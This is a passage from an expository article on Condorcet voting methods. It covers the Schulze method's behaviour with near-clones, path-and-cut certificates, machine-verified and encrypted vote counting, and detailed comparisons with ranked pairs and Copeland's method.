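| 4 | w, z, x, y |
| 3 | z, x, w, y |
| 2 | x, y, w, z |

Only 13 voters, or 1%, rank another candidate between x and y. Candidate x beats y by 1,280 votes, y beats z by 12, z beats x by 8, x beats w by 4 and w beats y by 2, while w and z tie. The Schulze method elects x, but z wins if y withdraws, and w wins if x withdraws. So one of the two similar candidates wins only if both run.

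The example depends on every contest except x's victory over y being nearly a tie. Suppose t voters separate x and y. Moving y next to x on their ballots would make the pair perfect clones. It would change each of y's margins, and therefore each path strength, by at most 2t, so the difference between two path strengths would change by at most 4t. If the winner without y leads every rival by more than 4t in path strength, then after y enters, an outsider who was winning still wins, and if x was winning, x or y wins. Here 13 voters separate the pair, so a lead of more than 52 would have been enough, but in the election without y, z leads w by only 4 and x by only 8.

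For pairs this close, the safety margin is 4% of the electorate. For typical political candidates, the margin is too large to be useful. Delemazure examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland, counting only the ballots that ranked every candidate, and found no perfect clones. The closest pair in each election had an average α of 0.24, which would require a lead of 96% of the electorate. Of the pairs with an α of at most 0.2, 99.4% were candidates from the same party. When Delemazure compared only candidates from different parties, the average α for the closest pair rose to 0.45.

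Perfect clones are much more common in small groups. They appeared in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges. Delemazure found them in 943 of 2,581 votes (36.5%) in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model, whereas random rankings of the same size would produce them in only 17.3%. The statements resembled one another because the model wrote them all from the same opinions.

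Since the guarantee does not extend to real candidates, the practical question is how often a close pair changes the result. Delemazure removed candidates from the recorded ballots and recomputed the winners under four rules. This table shows the share of pairs that passed the stricter test, in which either candidate can withdraw without harm. "Close" means an α above 0 and at most 0.2:

| Rule | Scotland, close pairs | Scotland, all pairs | Statements, close pairs | Statements, all pairs |
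|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 94% | 78% | 83% | 62% |
| Instant runoff | 94% | 76% | 85% | 62% |
| Borda count | 84% | 72% | 71% | 54% |
| First choices only | 84% | 66% | 73% | 48% |

The two clone-independent rules do better than the others, and their advantage over the Borda count is larger for close pairs than for pairs in general. In the skating competitions, all four rules passed for every close pair, because most competitions had a clear winner.

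The weaker test distinguishes less clearly between the rules. All four rules pass it for at least 90% of all pairs. In the votes on statements, instant runoff fails it less often for pairs that no voter ranks together (3%) than for pairs with an α of 0.4 (5%). When no voter ranks two candidates together, one of them is often near the bottom of every ballot and can withdraw without changing the result.

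Delemazure left the Schulze method out of these tests, expecting it to behave much like ranked pairs. That expectation is reasonable for elections like the Scottish ones. If no pair of candidates ties, the two methods can elect different winners only when the Smith set has at least four members, and large electorates rarely produce a Smith set of that size.

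## A second description by cuts, and results that can be checked

Schulze calls the method a slight modification of minimax. The resemblance is hard to see in the definition based on strongest paths, but it becomes clear if we consider how badly groups of candidates lose, as well as single candidates.

### The worst defeat of a set

For any set B that contains at least one candidate but not all of them, the worst defeat of B is the strongest link from a candidate outside B to one inside it. When links are measured by margins, this is the largest margin of an outsider over a member, and it is negative if every member beats every outsider.

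The 21-voter election has 14 such sets:

| Worst defeat | Sets |
|---|---|
| 3 | {d} |
| 5 | {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, c, d} |
| 7 | {c}, {c, d}, {b, c, d} |
| 9 | {b, d}, {a, b, d} |
| 17 | {b}, {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, b, c} |

On its own, b has a worst defeat of 17. The set {b, d} has a worst defeat of only 9, because d's victory over b is now within the set and no longer counts.

### Every strongest path has a matching cut

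A set that contains y but not x is a cut between them, since any path from x to y has to enter it somewhere. The worst defeats of these cuts determine the strength of the strongest path:

P[x,y] = the smallest worst defeat of any set that contains y but not x

For example, four sets contain b but not a. Their worst defeats are 17 for {b}, 17 for {b, c}, 9 for {b, d} and 7 for {b, c, d}. The smallest is 7, which is P[a,b].

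The proof has two halves.

**No path is stronger than any cut.** If a set of candidates B contains y but not x, every path from x to y includes a link that enters B, and that link is no stronger than B's worst defeat. A path is no stronger than its weakest link, so P[x,y] is at most B's worst defeat.

**Some cut is as weak as the strongest path.** Let s = P[x,y], and let B be the set of candidates other than x that x cannot reach by a path stronger than s. Then y is in B and x is not. Suppose a link from some u outside B to some v in B were stronger than s. Either u is x, or x can reach u by a path stronger than s. In both cases x could reach v by a path stronger than s, so v would not be in B. So no link into B is stronger than s.

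The second half also gives a quick way to find the cut from the table of path strengths. The cut consists of the candidates whose entries in row x are no larger than P[x,y]. This avoids searching through every set that contains y but not x. With m candidates there are 2^(m−2) such sets, far too many to search when m is large. In the 21-voter election, row d has entries 5 for a, 17 for b and 5 for c, so the cut that matches P[d,a] = 5 is {a, c}.

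### Minimax applied to sets

Minimax compares the worst defeats of single candidates, while the Schulze method compares the worst defeats of sets of candidates. Candidate x has a path victory over y exactly when some set containing x but not y has a smaller worst defeat than every set containing y but not x.

This explains why the Schulze method does not elect w, the minimax winner, in the nine-voter election from the first section. Since w loses to x, y and z, the set {x, y, z} has a worst defeat of −1, so each of its members has a path victory over w.

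Schulze uses β for the smallest worst defeat of any set, and defines the MinMax set as the union of all sets whose worst defeat equals β. In the 21-voter election, β is 3 and the MinMax set is {d}.

Every Schulze winner belongs to the MinMax set. To prove this, suppose u is in the MinMax set and v is not. Some set B with a worst defeat of β contains u but not v, so P[v,u] is at most β. Every set that contains v has a worst defeat greater than β, so P[u,v] is greater than β. Therefore u has a path victory over v, and v cannot win.

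If the MinMax set has only one member, that candidate is also the only minimax winner, because every other candidate has a larger worst defeat. The Schulze method and minimax then choose the same winner, as they do in most elections.

They disagree in an example with 30 voters that Schulze gives. Call the candidates p, q, r and s:

| Victory | Margin |
|---|---|
| s over q | 12 |
| r over s | 10 |
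| q over r | 8 |
| s over p | 6 |
| p over r | 4 |

The sixth contest, between p and q, does not affect what follows. Minimax elects p because its worst defeat is by 6, compared with 8 for r, 10 for s and 12 for q. But no link from p to the other three is stronger than 4, so the MinMax set is {q, r, s}. The Schulze method elects r and ranks p last.

A supporter of minimax could fairly object that if r wins, 19 of the 30 voters would rather have q, whereas if p wins, at most 18 would prefer any one other candidate. Schulze answers that clone independence comes first and keeping the overruled majority as small as possible comes second, and that the winner must therefore come from the MinMax set.

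This answer is convincing when the members of the set are clones. The three clones of d in the previous section each have a worst defeat of 7, but the worst defeat of the set as a whole is still 3. Here q, r and s are not clones, since p beats r but loses to s, so the answer is less convincing. Clone independence alone does not require a winner from the MinMax set either, since ranked pairs is independent of clones but can elect a candidate outside that set.

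### Dropping the weakest defeats by hand

The same winners come out of a procedure that needs only a drawing of the majority graph and an eraser. It is a version of the link-deleting algorithm for use by hand, and the name "Schwartz sequential dropping" comes from it. At each stage it keeps only the Schwartz set, leaving out anyone whom another candidate beats through a chain of victories with no chain back:

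1. Find the Schwartz set, using only the victories still in the drawing, and remove everyone else.
2. If no victories remain between the candidates, they are the winners.
3. Otherwise, erase the weakest victory, or all of the weakest if several are equal, and return to step 1.

In the 21-voter election, erasing d's victory over a removes nobody from the Schwartz set. Erasing c's victory over d leaves d undefeated, so the set shrinks to {d} and d wins.

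Without step 1, this procedure would be minimax, because erasing victories from the weakest upwards until somebody is undefeated picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. The 30-voter election shows the difference. After the victories of up to 4 are gone, p no longer beats anyone but still loses to s, so step 1 removes p. Erasing q's victory over r then leaves r undefeated. Under minimax, p would have stayed in, and erasing s's victory over p would have made p the winner.

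The procedure removes only losers, for much the same reason that the link-deleting algorithm does. Any path from a removed candidate back to whoever beat them includes an erased victory, a tie or a defeat, all of which are weaker than the remaining victories. It also removes every loser, because some Schulze winner's chain to that loser lasts longer than every chain back.

### A path and a cut as a certificate

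Paths and cuts together let readers check a result without repeating the computation. A path shows that P[x,y] is at least a certain size, and a cut shows that P[y,x] is at most a certain size.

To prove that d has a path victory over a, it is enough to give the path d, b, a and the set {d}. The links on the path have margins of 17 and 5, so its strength is 5. The links into {d} have margins of −1 from a, −17 from b and 3 from c. Every path from a to d must use one of these links, so its strength is below 5. Anyone who has the margins can check these five numbers by hand.

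The same set works against all of d's rivals, and extending the path to d, b, a, c reaches all of them with a strength of at least 5. This path and this set are therefore enough to prove that d beats every rival. Neither uses the contest between b and c, so d would still win however badly officials had miscounted it.

To certify a tied winner, the cut only has to show that no path back is stronger than the path out.

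Certificates stay short enough to check in larger elections. With a hundred candidates, a path has at most 99 links and at most 2,500 links enter any set, so checking one path victory takes at most 2,599 numbers, compared with the 970,200 checks in the Floyd–Warshall procedure. A certificate is also more useful than a recount by a second program when results conflict. If two programs disagree, we can't tell from their results alone which one is wrong, but we can trace the error in a faulty certificate to a specific link that is weaker or stronger than it should be.

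### Counting programs with machine-checked proofs

Dirk Pattinson and Mukesh Tiwari built certificates of this kind into a counting program in 2017. They used the proof assistant Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that every list of ballots has a set of Schulze winners and a certificate for it, and Coq can turn such a proof into a program that finds both. They also proved that a candidate has a valid certificate of winning exactly when that candidate meets the definition of a Schulze winner, so a certificate that passes the check cannot support a wrong result.

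The program's certificate has two parts. The first records how each ballot changes the margins. The second gives evidence that each winner wins and each loser loses. In place of a cut, it uses a set of pairs of candidates to show that certain paths do not exist. For a chosen strength k, every pair (x, y) in the set must pass two tests:

- The margin of x over y is less than k.
- For every candidate z, either the margin of x over z is less than k or the pair (z, y) is also in the set.

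Under the first test, a path of strength k or more from x cannot reach y in one step. Under the second, its first step can lead only to another candidate paired with y, and the same two tests apply to that candidate. The path therefore never reaches y. In the 21-voter election, the pairs (a, d), (b, d) and (c, d) pass both tests for k = 4. These pairs describe the cut {d} in another form, since they list the candidates on the other side of it.

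In tests, the first version of the program counted 100,000 ballots. Moses, Gore and colleagues, in *No More Excuses*, extended the work to elections with millions of ballots, mainly by storing the margins in a table instead of recomputing them from the ballots each time the program needed one. With four candidates, the new version could count about eight million randomly generated ballots on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Producing the certificate added little to the running time. Memory limited the number of ballots, because the program had to hold them all at once.

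Moses and colleagues argue that software for public elections should have both a correctness proof and a certificate for each count. A proof covers every possible election, but it cannot show that officials ran the right program on a computer nobody had tampered with. Nobody had verified Coq's translation of a proof into an ordinary program, so that step could also introduce errors. A certificate covers only one election, but observers can check it with their own short program on their own computers.

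Proving that a program follows the Schulze method does not prove that the method has good properties. The 2017 work left proofs of those properties for later, and *Machine Checked Properties of the Schulze Method* gives a machine-checked proof of one of them, that the Coq program elects the Condorcet winner. *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (2025) describes a library of verified programs for other methods, including instant-runoff voting and the Borda count.

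### Checking a count without seeing the ballots

Observers need to see the ballots to check the first part of the certificate, and showing them can destroy the secrecy of the vote. Ten candidates allow 3,628,800 complete rankings, so a ranking can identify the voter. A vote buyer can tell the voter to put a certain candidate first and the others in an unusual order, then look for that order among the published ballots. Tiwari, Pattinson and Haines (2021), in *Verifiable Homomorphic Tallying for the Schulze Vote Counting Scheme*, report that a political writer in Tasmania used Facebook to link 15 similar published ballots to one family.

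Their solution is to publish only encrypted ballots and add them up without decrypting them. They use a form of ElGamal encryption, which turns a number m into the pair (g^r, h^r · g^m), where g and h are public and r is random. Multiplying two of these pairs entry by entry gives

(g^(r₁+r₂), h^(r₁+r₂) · g^(m₁+m₂))

which is an encryption of m₁ + m₂. This suits the Schulze method because a margin is a sum. Each ballot adds 1 to the margin of a over b if it ranks a higher, −1 if it ranks b higher and 0 if it ranks them equally. Officials can therefore compute all the margins in encrypted form and decrypt only the totals. The paths and cuts need nothing else.

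Encryption makes two new kinds of cheating possible. A voter could submit an encrypted 50 instead of a 1, and officials could announce false totals. Tiwari and colleagues prevent both with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince an observer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One set of proofs shows that every ballot is valid, and another shows that the officials decrypted the totals honestly.

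Tiwari and colleagues proved in Coq that this way of counting is correct, and case studies showed that it is feasible. The proof takes the basic properties of the encryption as axioms, and the program uses an outside library to do the encryption, so the proof does not rule out errors in that library.

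## Comparison with ranked pairs

In the 21-voter election, ranked pairs uses the same six margins as the Schulze method but elects candidate a instead of d. A certificate that d is the Schulze winner does not prove that d should win. Both methods elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one and protect against clones, so these requirements are not a reason to choose one over the other.

### The procedure

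Tideman proposed ranked pairs in 1987, in the same article as the clone condition. The method builds a ranking from the largest majorities down:

1. List the victories from largest to smallest.
2. Go down the list. Skip a victory if it would complete a cycle with victories already accepted, and accept it otherwise.
3. Rank the candidates so that every accepted victory points downwards. The candidate at the top wins.

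In the 21-voter election, this takes six steps:

| Victory | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| d over b | 17 | accept |
| c over b | 9 | accept |
| a over c | 7 | accept |
| b over a | 5 | skip, because a beats c and c beats b |
| c over d | 3 | accept |
| d over a | 1 | skip, because a beats c and c beats d |

The order is a, c, d, b, so a wins.

In Schulze's description, ranked pairs records a skipped victory in the opposite direction. This does not change the ranking, because a chain of accepted victories already leads that way. Ranked pairs therefore always ranks every candidate if no pair ties and all the victories differ in size, whereas the Schulze method sometimes leaves candidates unranked under the same conditions. In the 63-voter election, where the path victories left x and y unranked, ranked pairs skips only z's victory over w and gives the order w, x, y, z.

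In a cycle of three, ranked pairs accepts the two larger victories and skips the smallest, so it elects the same candidate as the Schulze method. With four or more candidates, one victory can belong to several cycles, and the two methods treat such victories differently.

### Why the methods elect different candidates

The two orders differ only in the position of d, which comes first under the Schulze method and third under ranked pairs. Both methods place a above b, although b beats a by 5, because the chain from a through c to b is stronger. Only ranked pairs places c above d, which c beats by 3.

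Under the Schulze method, the path d, b, a, c overrides c's victory over d, because its weakest link, b's victory over a, has a margin of 5, which is greater than 3. The path a, c, b in turn overrides b's victory over a, so the Schulze order places a above b. Yet placing d above c still depends on b's victory over a. Under ranked pairs, a skipped victory never counts again. Without b's victory over a, d's only path to c runs through a and starts with a margin of 1, which is too small to override c's victory over d.

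Zavist and Tideman found a test for this difference, which *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (Brill and Fischer, 2012) restates. A ranking is a possible result of ranked pairs exactly when, for every x ranked above y, some path from x to y only moves down the ranking and is at least as strong as the direct link from y to x. The order a, c, d, b passes because the paths a, c, b and a, c, d only move down and are at least as strong as the victories of b and d over a. The Schulze order d, a, c, b fails because the path d, b, a, c moves up the ranking from b to a.

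### A smaller majority against the winner, or a better order

Each method does better by its own standard:

| | Ranked pairs: a, c, d, b | Schulze: d, a, c, b |
|---|---|---|
| Victories over the winner | 5 and 1 | 3 |
| Victories that the order overrules | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |

The largest majority against the winner is smaller if d wins. But the Schulze and ranked pairs orders differ on two majorities, and the Schulze order overrules the larger one, 3 against 1.

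The advantage of ranked pairs holds in every election in which no pair ties and all victories differ in size. When its order is compared with any other ranking, the ranked pairs order always respects the largest victory on which the two differ. If it instead placed y above x despite x's victory over y, the method must have skipped this victory because a chain of larger accepted victories already led from y to x. The other ranking respects those larger victories too, so it also places y above x, which contradicts the assumption that the two differ on this victory.

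The advantage of the Schulze method is only a tendency. Its winner comes from the MinMax set, which usually contains the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, but not always. Schulze measured the tendency by simulating a million elections for each number of candidates. He arranged the results so that all the candidates formed one majority cycle, and otherwise chose the victories and their order of size at random. The table shows how often pairs of methods elected the same candidate:

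| Candidates | Schulze and minimax | Ranked pairs and minimax | Schulze and ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.0% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
| 6 | 92.3% | 68.8% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| 50 | 98.4% | 19.6% | 19.8% |

In the simulation with six candidates, there were 235,338 elections in which the Schulze method agreed with minimax and ranked pairs did not, and 668 in which the reverse was true. Schulze argues that this makes the Schulze winner a desirable choice, since the method nearly always keeps the majority against the winner as small as possible. The simulation is weak evidence of how often the methods disagree in practice, because large electorates rarely produce a cycle of four or more candidates.

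The size of the gain matters as well as its frequency. Schulze gives an example with 97 voters and six candidates, here called u, v, w, x, y and z. The margins are the odd numbers from 29 down to 1, and from largest to smallest the victories are v over y, w over x, x over y, u over y, y over w, w over v, v over u, u over z, y over z, v over x, z over x, x over u, z over v, w over u and z over w. The results are:

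| Method | Order | Largest victory over the winner | Victories that the order overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | u, v, w, x, y, z | 17 | 21, 19, 17, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| Ranked pairs | w, v, x, u, y, z | 21 | 21, 9, 5, 1 |

The Schulze method elects u, though 57 voters would rather have v. Ranked pairs elects w, though 59 would rather have y. The Schulze result therefore goes against two fewer voters in these comparisons, but its order overrules eight of the 15 majorities, while the ranked pairs order overrules four.

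If the election fills a single post and nobody uses the rest of the order, the majority against the winner matters more, even if the difference is small. If the order also decides who gets a second seat or who replaces a winner who resigns, ranked pairs is the better choice. Munger (2022), in *The best Condorcet-compatible election method*, prefers ranked pairs even for electing one candidate, partly because of what happens when a candidate withdraws. Parkes and Xia (2012), in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison Between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, recommend considering ranked pairs because it is computationally harder for a strategic voter to manipulate.

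### Properties that both methods have

The main guarantees of the Schulze method also hold for ranked pairs, often for simpler reasons.

No candidate outside the Smith set beats anyone inside it, so no chain of victories leads from an outsider to a member. A member's victory over an outsider therefore never completes a cycle, and ranked pairs accepts it. All members finish above all outsiders, and a Condorcet winner finishes first because it is the only member.

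Reversing every ballot reverses every pairwise victory without changing its size. A set of victories forms a cycle afterwards exactly when it formed one before. So if all the victories differ in size, ranked pairs keeps or discards each one as before, and its final order is reversed. The Schulze order is also reversed.

The Schulze method and ranked pairs are both monotonic, meaning that moving the winner up on some ballots, without changing the order of the other candidates, never makes the winner lose. Such a change can only strengthen links from the winner and weaken links to the winner. Under the Schulze method, paths from the winner use none of the weakened links, and paths to the winner use none of the strengthened ones, so no other candidate gains a path victory over the winner. Under ranked pairs, the winner is at the top of the ranking, so a downward path can use a link from the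 winner but never one to the winner. The old ranking therefore still passes the test with downward paths.

Each candidate outside a set of clones has the same margin against every clone, so clones always create some equal victories. Ranked pairs is still independent of clones if all the other victories differ in size. In that case, if a chain of victories overrides an outsider's victory over one clone, a matching chain overrides the outsider's victory over every other clone. Equal victories among the original candidates can break this independence.

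### When the first or last candidate withdraws

Ranked pairs also satisfies local independence of irrelevant alternatives, a weaker form of Arrow's condition. The local condition requires that removing the candidate ranked first or last not change the order of the others.

Accepted victories all point down the ranking, so none leads from the last candidate to anyone else. The last candidate is therefore never in the middle of a chain that makes the method skip a victory between two others. Removing that candidate breaks none of these chains and creates no new ones, so every other decision stays the same. The argument for the first candidate is similar, because no accepted victory leads to that candidate.

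The Schulze method fails this condition in the 21-voter election. Candidate b comes last under both methods. If b withdraws, the ranked pairs order is still a, c, d, but the Schulze order changes from d, a, c to a, c, d, because d's strongest paths ran through b.

Removing the winner can also change the order of the remaining candidates. Reversing all 21 ballots makes the Schulze order b, c, a, d. If b then withdraws, c beats a by 7, d beats c by 3 and a beats d by 1. The new order is d, c, a, so d, who was last, wins the seat.

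Munger objects that if the order reflects merit at all, the runner-up should win when the winner does not run. In a published correction, Munger (2024) withdrew the original article's further claim that under the Schulze method the runner-up could drop to last place among the remaining candidates. Schulze proves that removing the first or last candidate never completely reverses the order of the rest.

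Ranked pairs does not guarantee that the winner stays the same when a candidate from the middle of the order withdraws. In the 21-voter election, if the runner-up c withdraws, d beats both a and b and wins instead of a. No other loser can change the ranked pairs result by withdrawing, whereas the Schulze winner changes if either a or b withdraws.

### Equal victories and the repair of 1989

When two victories are the same size, the result of ranked pairs can depend on which comes first. Tideman's 1987 version elects every candidate who wins under at least one order of the equal victories. It treats all voters and all candidates alike, but it is clone independent only in most cases. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) puts the exceptions at a small fraction of settings. The following five candidates produce one of these exceptions:

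| Victory | Margin |
|---|---|
| p over t | 17 |
| s over r | 15 |
| q over r | 13 |
| p over q | 11 |
| r over p | 11 |
| t over s | 9 |
| s over p | 7 |
| q over s | 5 |
| q over t | 3 |
| r over t | 1 |

Candidates p, q and r form a cycle, so ranked pairs can accept only one of the two victories of 11. If it considers p over q first, s has no chain to t, so the method accepts t's victory over s, and p wins. If it considers r over p first, s can reach t through r and p but has no chain to q. The method therefore accepts q's victory over s, and q wins, so s loses in both cases.

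If p is replaced with two clones, p1 and p2, where p1 beats p2 by one vote, there are four victories of 11, and their order can differ between the clones. If p1 over q and r over p2 come first, the method accepts both. Candidate s then reaches t through r and p2, and q through p1, so the method skips both victories over s. As a result, s can win, which it could not do before p was cloned.

Zavist and Tideman prevented this in 1989 by using one voter's ballot to order equal victories. When two pairs of candidates have equal margins, the pair whose better-ranked member is higher on that ballot comes first. If the pairs share that member, their other members determine the order. If the two candidates in a pair tie, the ballot determines which one beats the other. The clones are next to each other on the ballot, so the order can no longer split them in the way that helped s.

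This repair gives one voter's ballot a special role. Brill and Fischer note that choosing the ballot at random gives every voter the same chance of having that role. Most computer scientists instead study a version that fixes an order of the pairs before the election, which favours some candidates. For example, in an election with two candidates and two voters who disagree, the fixed order alone decides who wins.

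### Finding every possible winner

The 1987 version is also hard to compute. Brill and Fischer proved that deciding whether a given candidate wins under some order of the equal victories is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Earlier authors had assumed that finding the winners was easy, and some of their proofs relied on this.

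A yes answer is easy to check, since the downward-path test quickly confirms that a ranking with the candidate on top is a possible result. To show that finding such a ranking is hard, Brill and Fischer turn logical formulas into elections. A formula consists of clauses such as "A is true or B is false", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable gets four candidates, T, T′, F and F′:

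- T beats F′ by 4, and F beats T′ by 4.
- T′ beats T by 2, and F′ beats F by 2.

These victories form a cycle, so ranked pairs can accept only one of the two smaller ones. Accepting T′ over T sets the variable to true, and accepting F′ over F sets it to false. Each clause also has a candidate, who beats w, the candidate in question, by 2. Candidate w beats every T′ and F′ by 2, and each T and F beats the candidates of the clauses that its value satisfies, also by 2. All other pairs tie. To win, w needs a chain to every clause candidate, and the only chains strong enough lead from w through T′ and T, or through F′ and F, to a clause that the chosen value satisfies. So w can win exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole formula.

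*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) shows that the problem remains NP-complete with only eight voters if the number of candidates is unbounded. Equal victories are most common in small electorates with many candidates. Large elections with few candidates rarely have enough equal victories to make the search difficult. *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) develops search methods for the difficult cases.

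An organisation that uses a drawn ballot avoids the problem, because ranked pairs is fast once the order is fixed. Schulze found the winners of a million random ten-candidate elections on a laptop in 3.0 seconds with ranked pairs and 0.9 seconds with the Schulze method. With 40 candidates, the times were 85.2 and 10.4 seconds, still less than a ten-thousandth of a second per election. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, a 2021 simulation study, includes the Zavist–Tideman version because winners under the 1987 version are hard to compute.

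*Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) proves that ranked pairs with a fixed order is P-complete, which suggests that dividing the work among many processors would not speed it up much on very large data sets. Each decision in ranked pairs may depend on all the earlier ones, whereas the max-min products that give the Schulze path strengths are easy to divide.

In practice, ranked pairs can also make disputes hard to settle. A losing candidate might ask whether a different order of the equal victories would have changed the result. Officials can prove that it would have by producing a ranking, but they may have no short proof that it would not. Brill and Fischer show that confirming a sole winner under every order is hard in the same way. The Schulze method avoids this difficulty because paths and cuts certify all its tied winners. *Cost-Free Neutrality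 for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) shows that a close relative of ranked pairs avoids it too, even though that method also works down the list of victories.

### Choosing the right clone

Ranked pairs can also choose correctly within a clone set, which the basic Schulze method cannot always do. When d split into d and d′, with 11 voters preferring d and 10 preferring d′, the Schulze method left the two tied because of paths that use b's victory over a. Ranked pairs skips that victory, so the direct result stands and d finishes above d′.

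Whether this always works depends on how ties are broken. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, proved that the Zavist–Tideman version is composition consistent whichever fixed voter's ballot is used to break ties. They also examined a compromise suggested by Holliday and Pacuit, which runs the method once with each voter's ballot as the tie-breaker and elects everyone who wins at least once. This treats all voters alike but is not composition consistent. If one voter ranks the candidates x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x, the compromise elects x and z. However, x and y are clones that tie with z as a group and with each other, so composition consistency would require y to win as well.

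| Version of ranked pairs | Clone independent | Composition consistent | Fast to compute | Treats voters alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders of equal victories (1987) | no | no | no | yes |
| One voter's ballot (1989) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Every voter's ballot in turn | yes | no | yes | yes |

Schulze's repair makes the same compromise as ranked pairs by relying on drawn ballots when links are equally strong. But ranked pairs needs fewer additional rules, since the 1989 version only specifies the order of the list.

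Candidates may also find the protection against clones easier to recognise under ranked pairs. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that ranked pairs meets a formal standard of obviousness and that the Schulze method does not. The proof relies on the fact that ranked pairs works in natural rounds, each of which adds the largest remaining majority. The Schulze method has no such rounds, and officials must still choose an order in which to compare the candidates after computing the path strengths.

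## Comparison with Copeland's method

Copeland's method elects the candidate with the most pairwise victories, whatever their size. In the 21-voter election, it elects neither the Schulze winner alone nor the ranked pairs winner:

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Victories |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | b, d | 1 |
| b | a | c, d | 1 |
| c | b, d | a | 2 |
| d | a, b | c | 2 |

Candidates c and d tie for first place. Candidate d beats b by 17 votes and a by only 1, but Copeland's method counts each as one victory. Candidate a, who wins under ranked pairs, ties for last place.

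### From Llull to Copeland

The idea is almost 500 years older than Condorcet's work. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) summarises a treatise of 1299 in which Ramon Llull, a Catalan philosopher and missionary, described the election of an abbess. The 20 eligible nuns narrowed the field to seven by a form of plurality voting, then added two more in the same way. The nine finalists were compared in pairs, which takes 36 contests instead of the 190 needed for all 20.

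Llull hoped that the Church would also choose abbots, bishops and perhaps popes in this way, but the idea never caught on. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) notes that Llull did not require voters to have consistent rankings. A voter could prefer c to d, d to e and e to c, because only the pairwise contests counted. Arthur Copeland, an American mathematician, proposed nearly the same rule in a lecture in 1951.

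The two versions differ when a pair ties. Llull gave both candidates a full point, as if each had won. Copeland's method usually gives them half a point each, though some authors give them nothing. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* notes that Llull's and Copeland's versions can elect different winners from the same ballots. The earlier example of a weak Condorcet winner shows how much this can matter. Candidate w ties with x, y and z, who form a majority cycle:

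| Points for a tie | Score of w | Score of x, y and z | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 each | x, y, z |
| ½ | 1½ | 1½ each | all four |
| 1 | 3 | 2 each | w |

If ties earn no points, w is the only candidate who does not win, even though w is the only one who never lost a contest. When an odd number of voters rank everyone without ties, no pair can tie, so all versions of Copeland's method give the same result.

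### What the size of a victory adds

In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted Condorcet methods into three classes by the information they need. C1 methods, such as Copeland's, need only the direction of each pairwise victory. C2 methods, which include the Schulze method, ranked pairs and minimax, also need the size of the majorities. Methods in the third class need more than the pairwise counts, such as the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff voting.

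Copeland's method considers only whether each pairwise contest was won, lost or tied, so it avoids the argument over how to measure a victory. In the earlier 14-voter election with unranked candidates, the Schulze winner was x, y or z depending on whether victories were measured by margins, ratios, winning votes or losing votes. Copeland's result is the same under all four measures, and a miscount cannot affect it unless it changes who won a contest or whether it was a tie. The method also works where victories have no natural size. Faliszewski and colleagues compare it to the group stage of the football World Cup, where a win is worth three points and a draw one.

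Copeland's method cannot choose between three candidates in a cycle. Suppose x beats y by 1 vote, y beats z by 1,001 and z beats x by 1,001. The Schulze method elects y, whose only defeat is by a single vote. If only the directions of the victories count, the three candidates are in identical positions, each with one victory and one defeat, so any C1 method that treats the candidates alike must elect all three.

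Holliday and Pacuit consider this a defect. They propose that if several candidates tie, it should be possible to make any one of them the sole winner by enlarging existing victories, without reversing any. The Schulze method and ranked pairs meet this requirement. No C1 method that treats all voters and all candidates alike can meet it, because under such a method larger victories never break the tie in a cycle of three.

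### Reversing the closest contest

The closest contest in the 21-voter election is between d and a, which d wins by 11 votes to 10. Suppose a won it by 11 to 10 instead and every other margin stayed the same:

| Method | Winner if d beats a | Winner if a beats d |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | c and d | a and c |
| Schulze | d | d |
| Ranked pairs | a | a |

Under Copeland's method, one victory moves from d to a, so a replaces d as a winner. The Schulze result stays the same because neither the strongest path from d to a nor the strongest path from a to d uses the direct link between them. Ranked pairs considers the contest between a and d last, after larger victories have already placed a above d.

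A single voter could have almost this effect. If one of the four voters with the ballot d, b, a, c moved d down to third place, a would beat d by 1. The only other margin to change would be d's over b, which would fall from 17 to 15. All three methods would then give the results in the right-hand column.

The Schulze method can be just as sensitive to one voter, but this happens when margins in different contests are nearly equal, whereas Copeland's method is sensitive to contests that are nearly tied. If one of the two voters with the ballot b, a, d, c swapped d and c, c's margin over d would rise from 3 to 5. It would then equal b's margin over a, and a would tie with d for the Schulze win. Copeland's winners would still be c and d.

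### Clones bring extra victories

Copeland's method is not clone independent, because beating two clones counts as two victories. Suppose two clones replace one candidate in the 21-voter election, and a majority prefers one clone to the other:

| Candidate replaced | Copeland winners | Victories of each winner |
|---|---|---|
| a | d | 3 |
| b | c and d | 3 |
| c | the preferred clone of c | 3 |
| d | c and the preferred clone of d | 3 |

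Cloning a breaks the tie in favour of d, who beats both clones, while c loses to both. Cloning c breaks the tie in favour of the preferred clone of c, who beats b, d and the other clone. The supporters of c could therefore win outright by nominating a second, slightly less popular version of their candidate.

Adding clones can even make a candidate win who was not among the original winners. If five clones replace c and each beats two of the other clones, each has four victories, since it also beats b and d. But a, which originally tied for last place, beats all five clones and wins alone. Under the Schulze method, d wins despite these clones.

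### The Smith set and covered candidates

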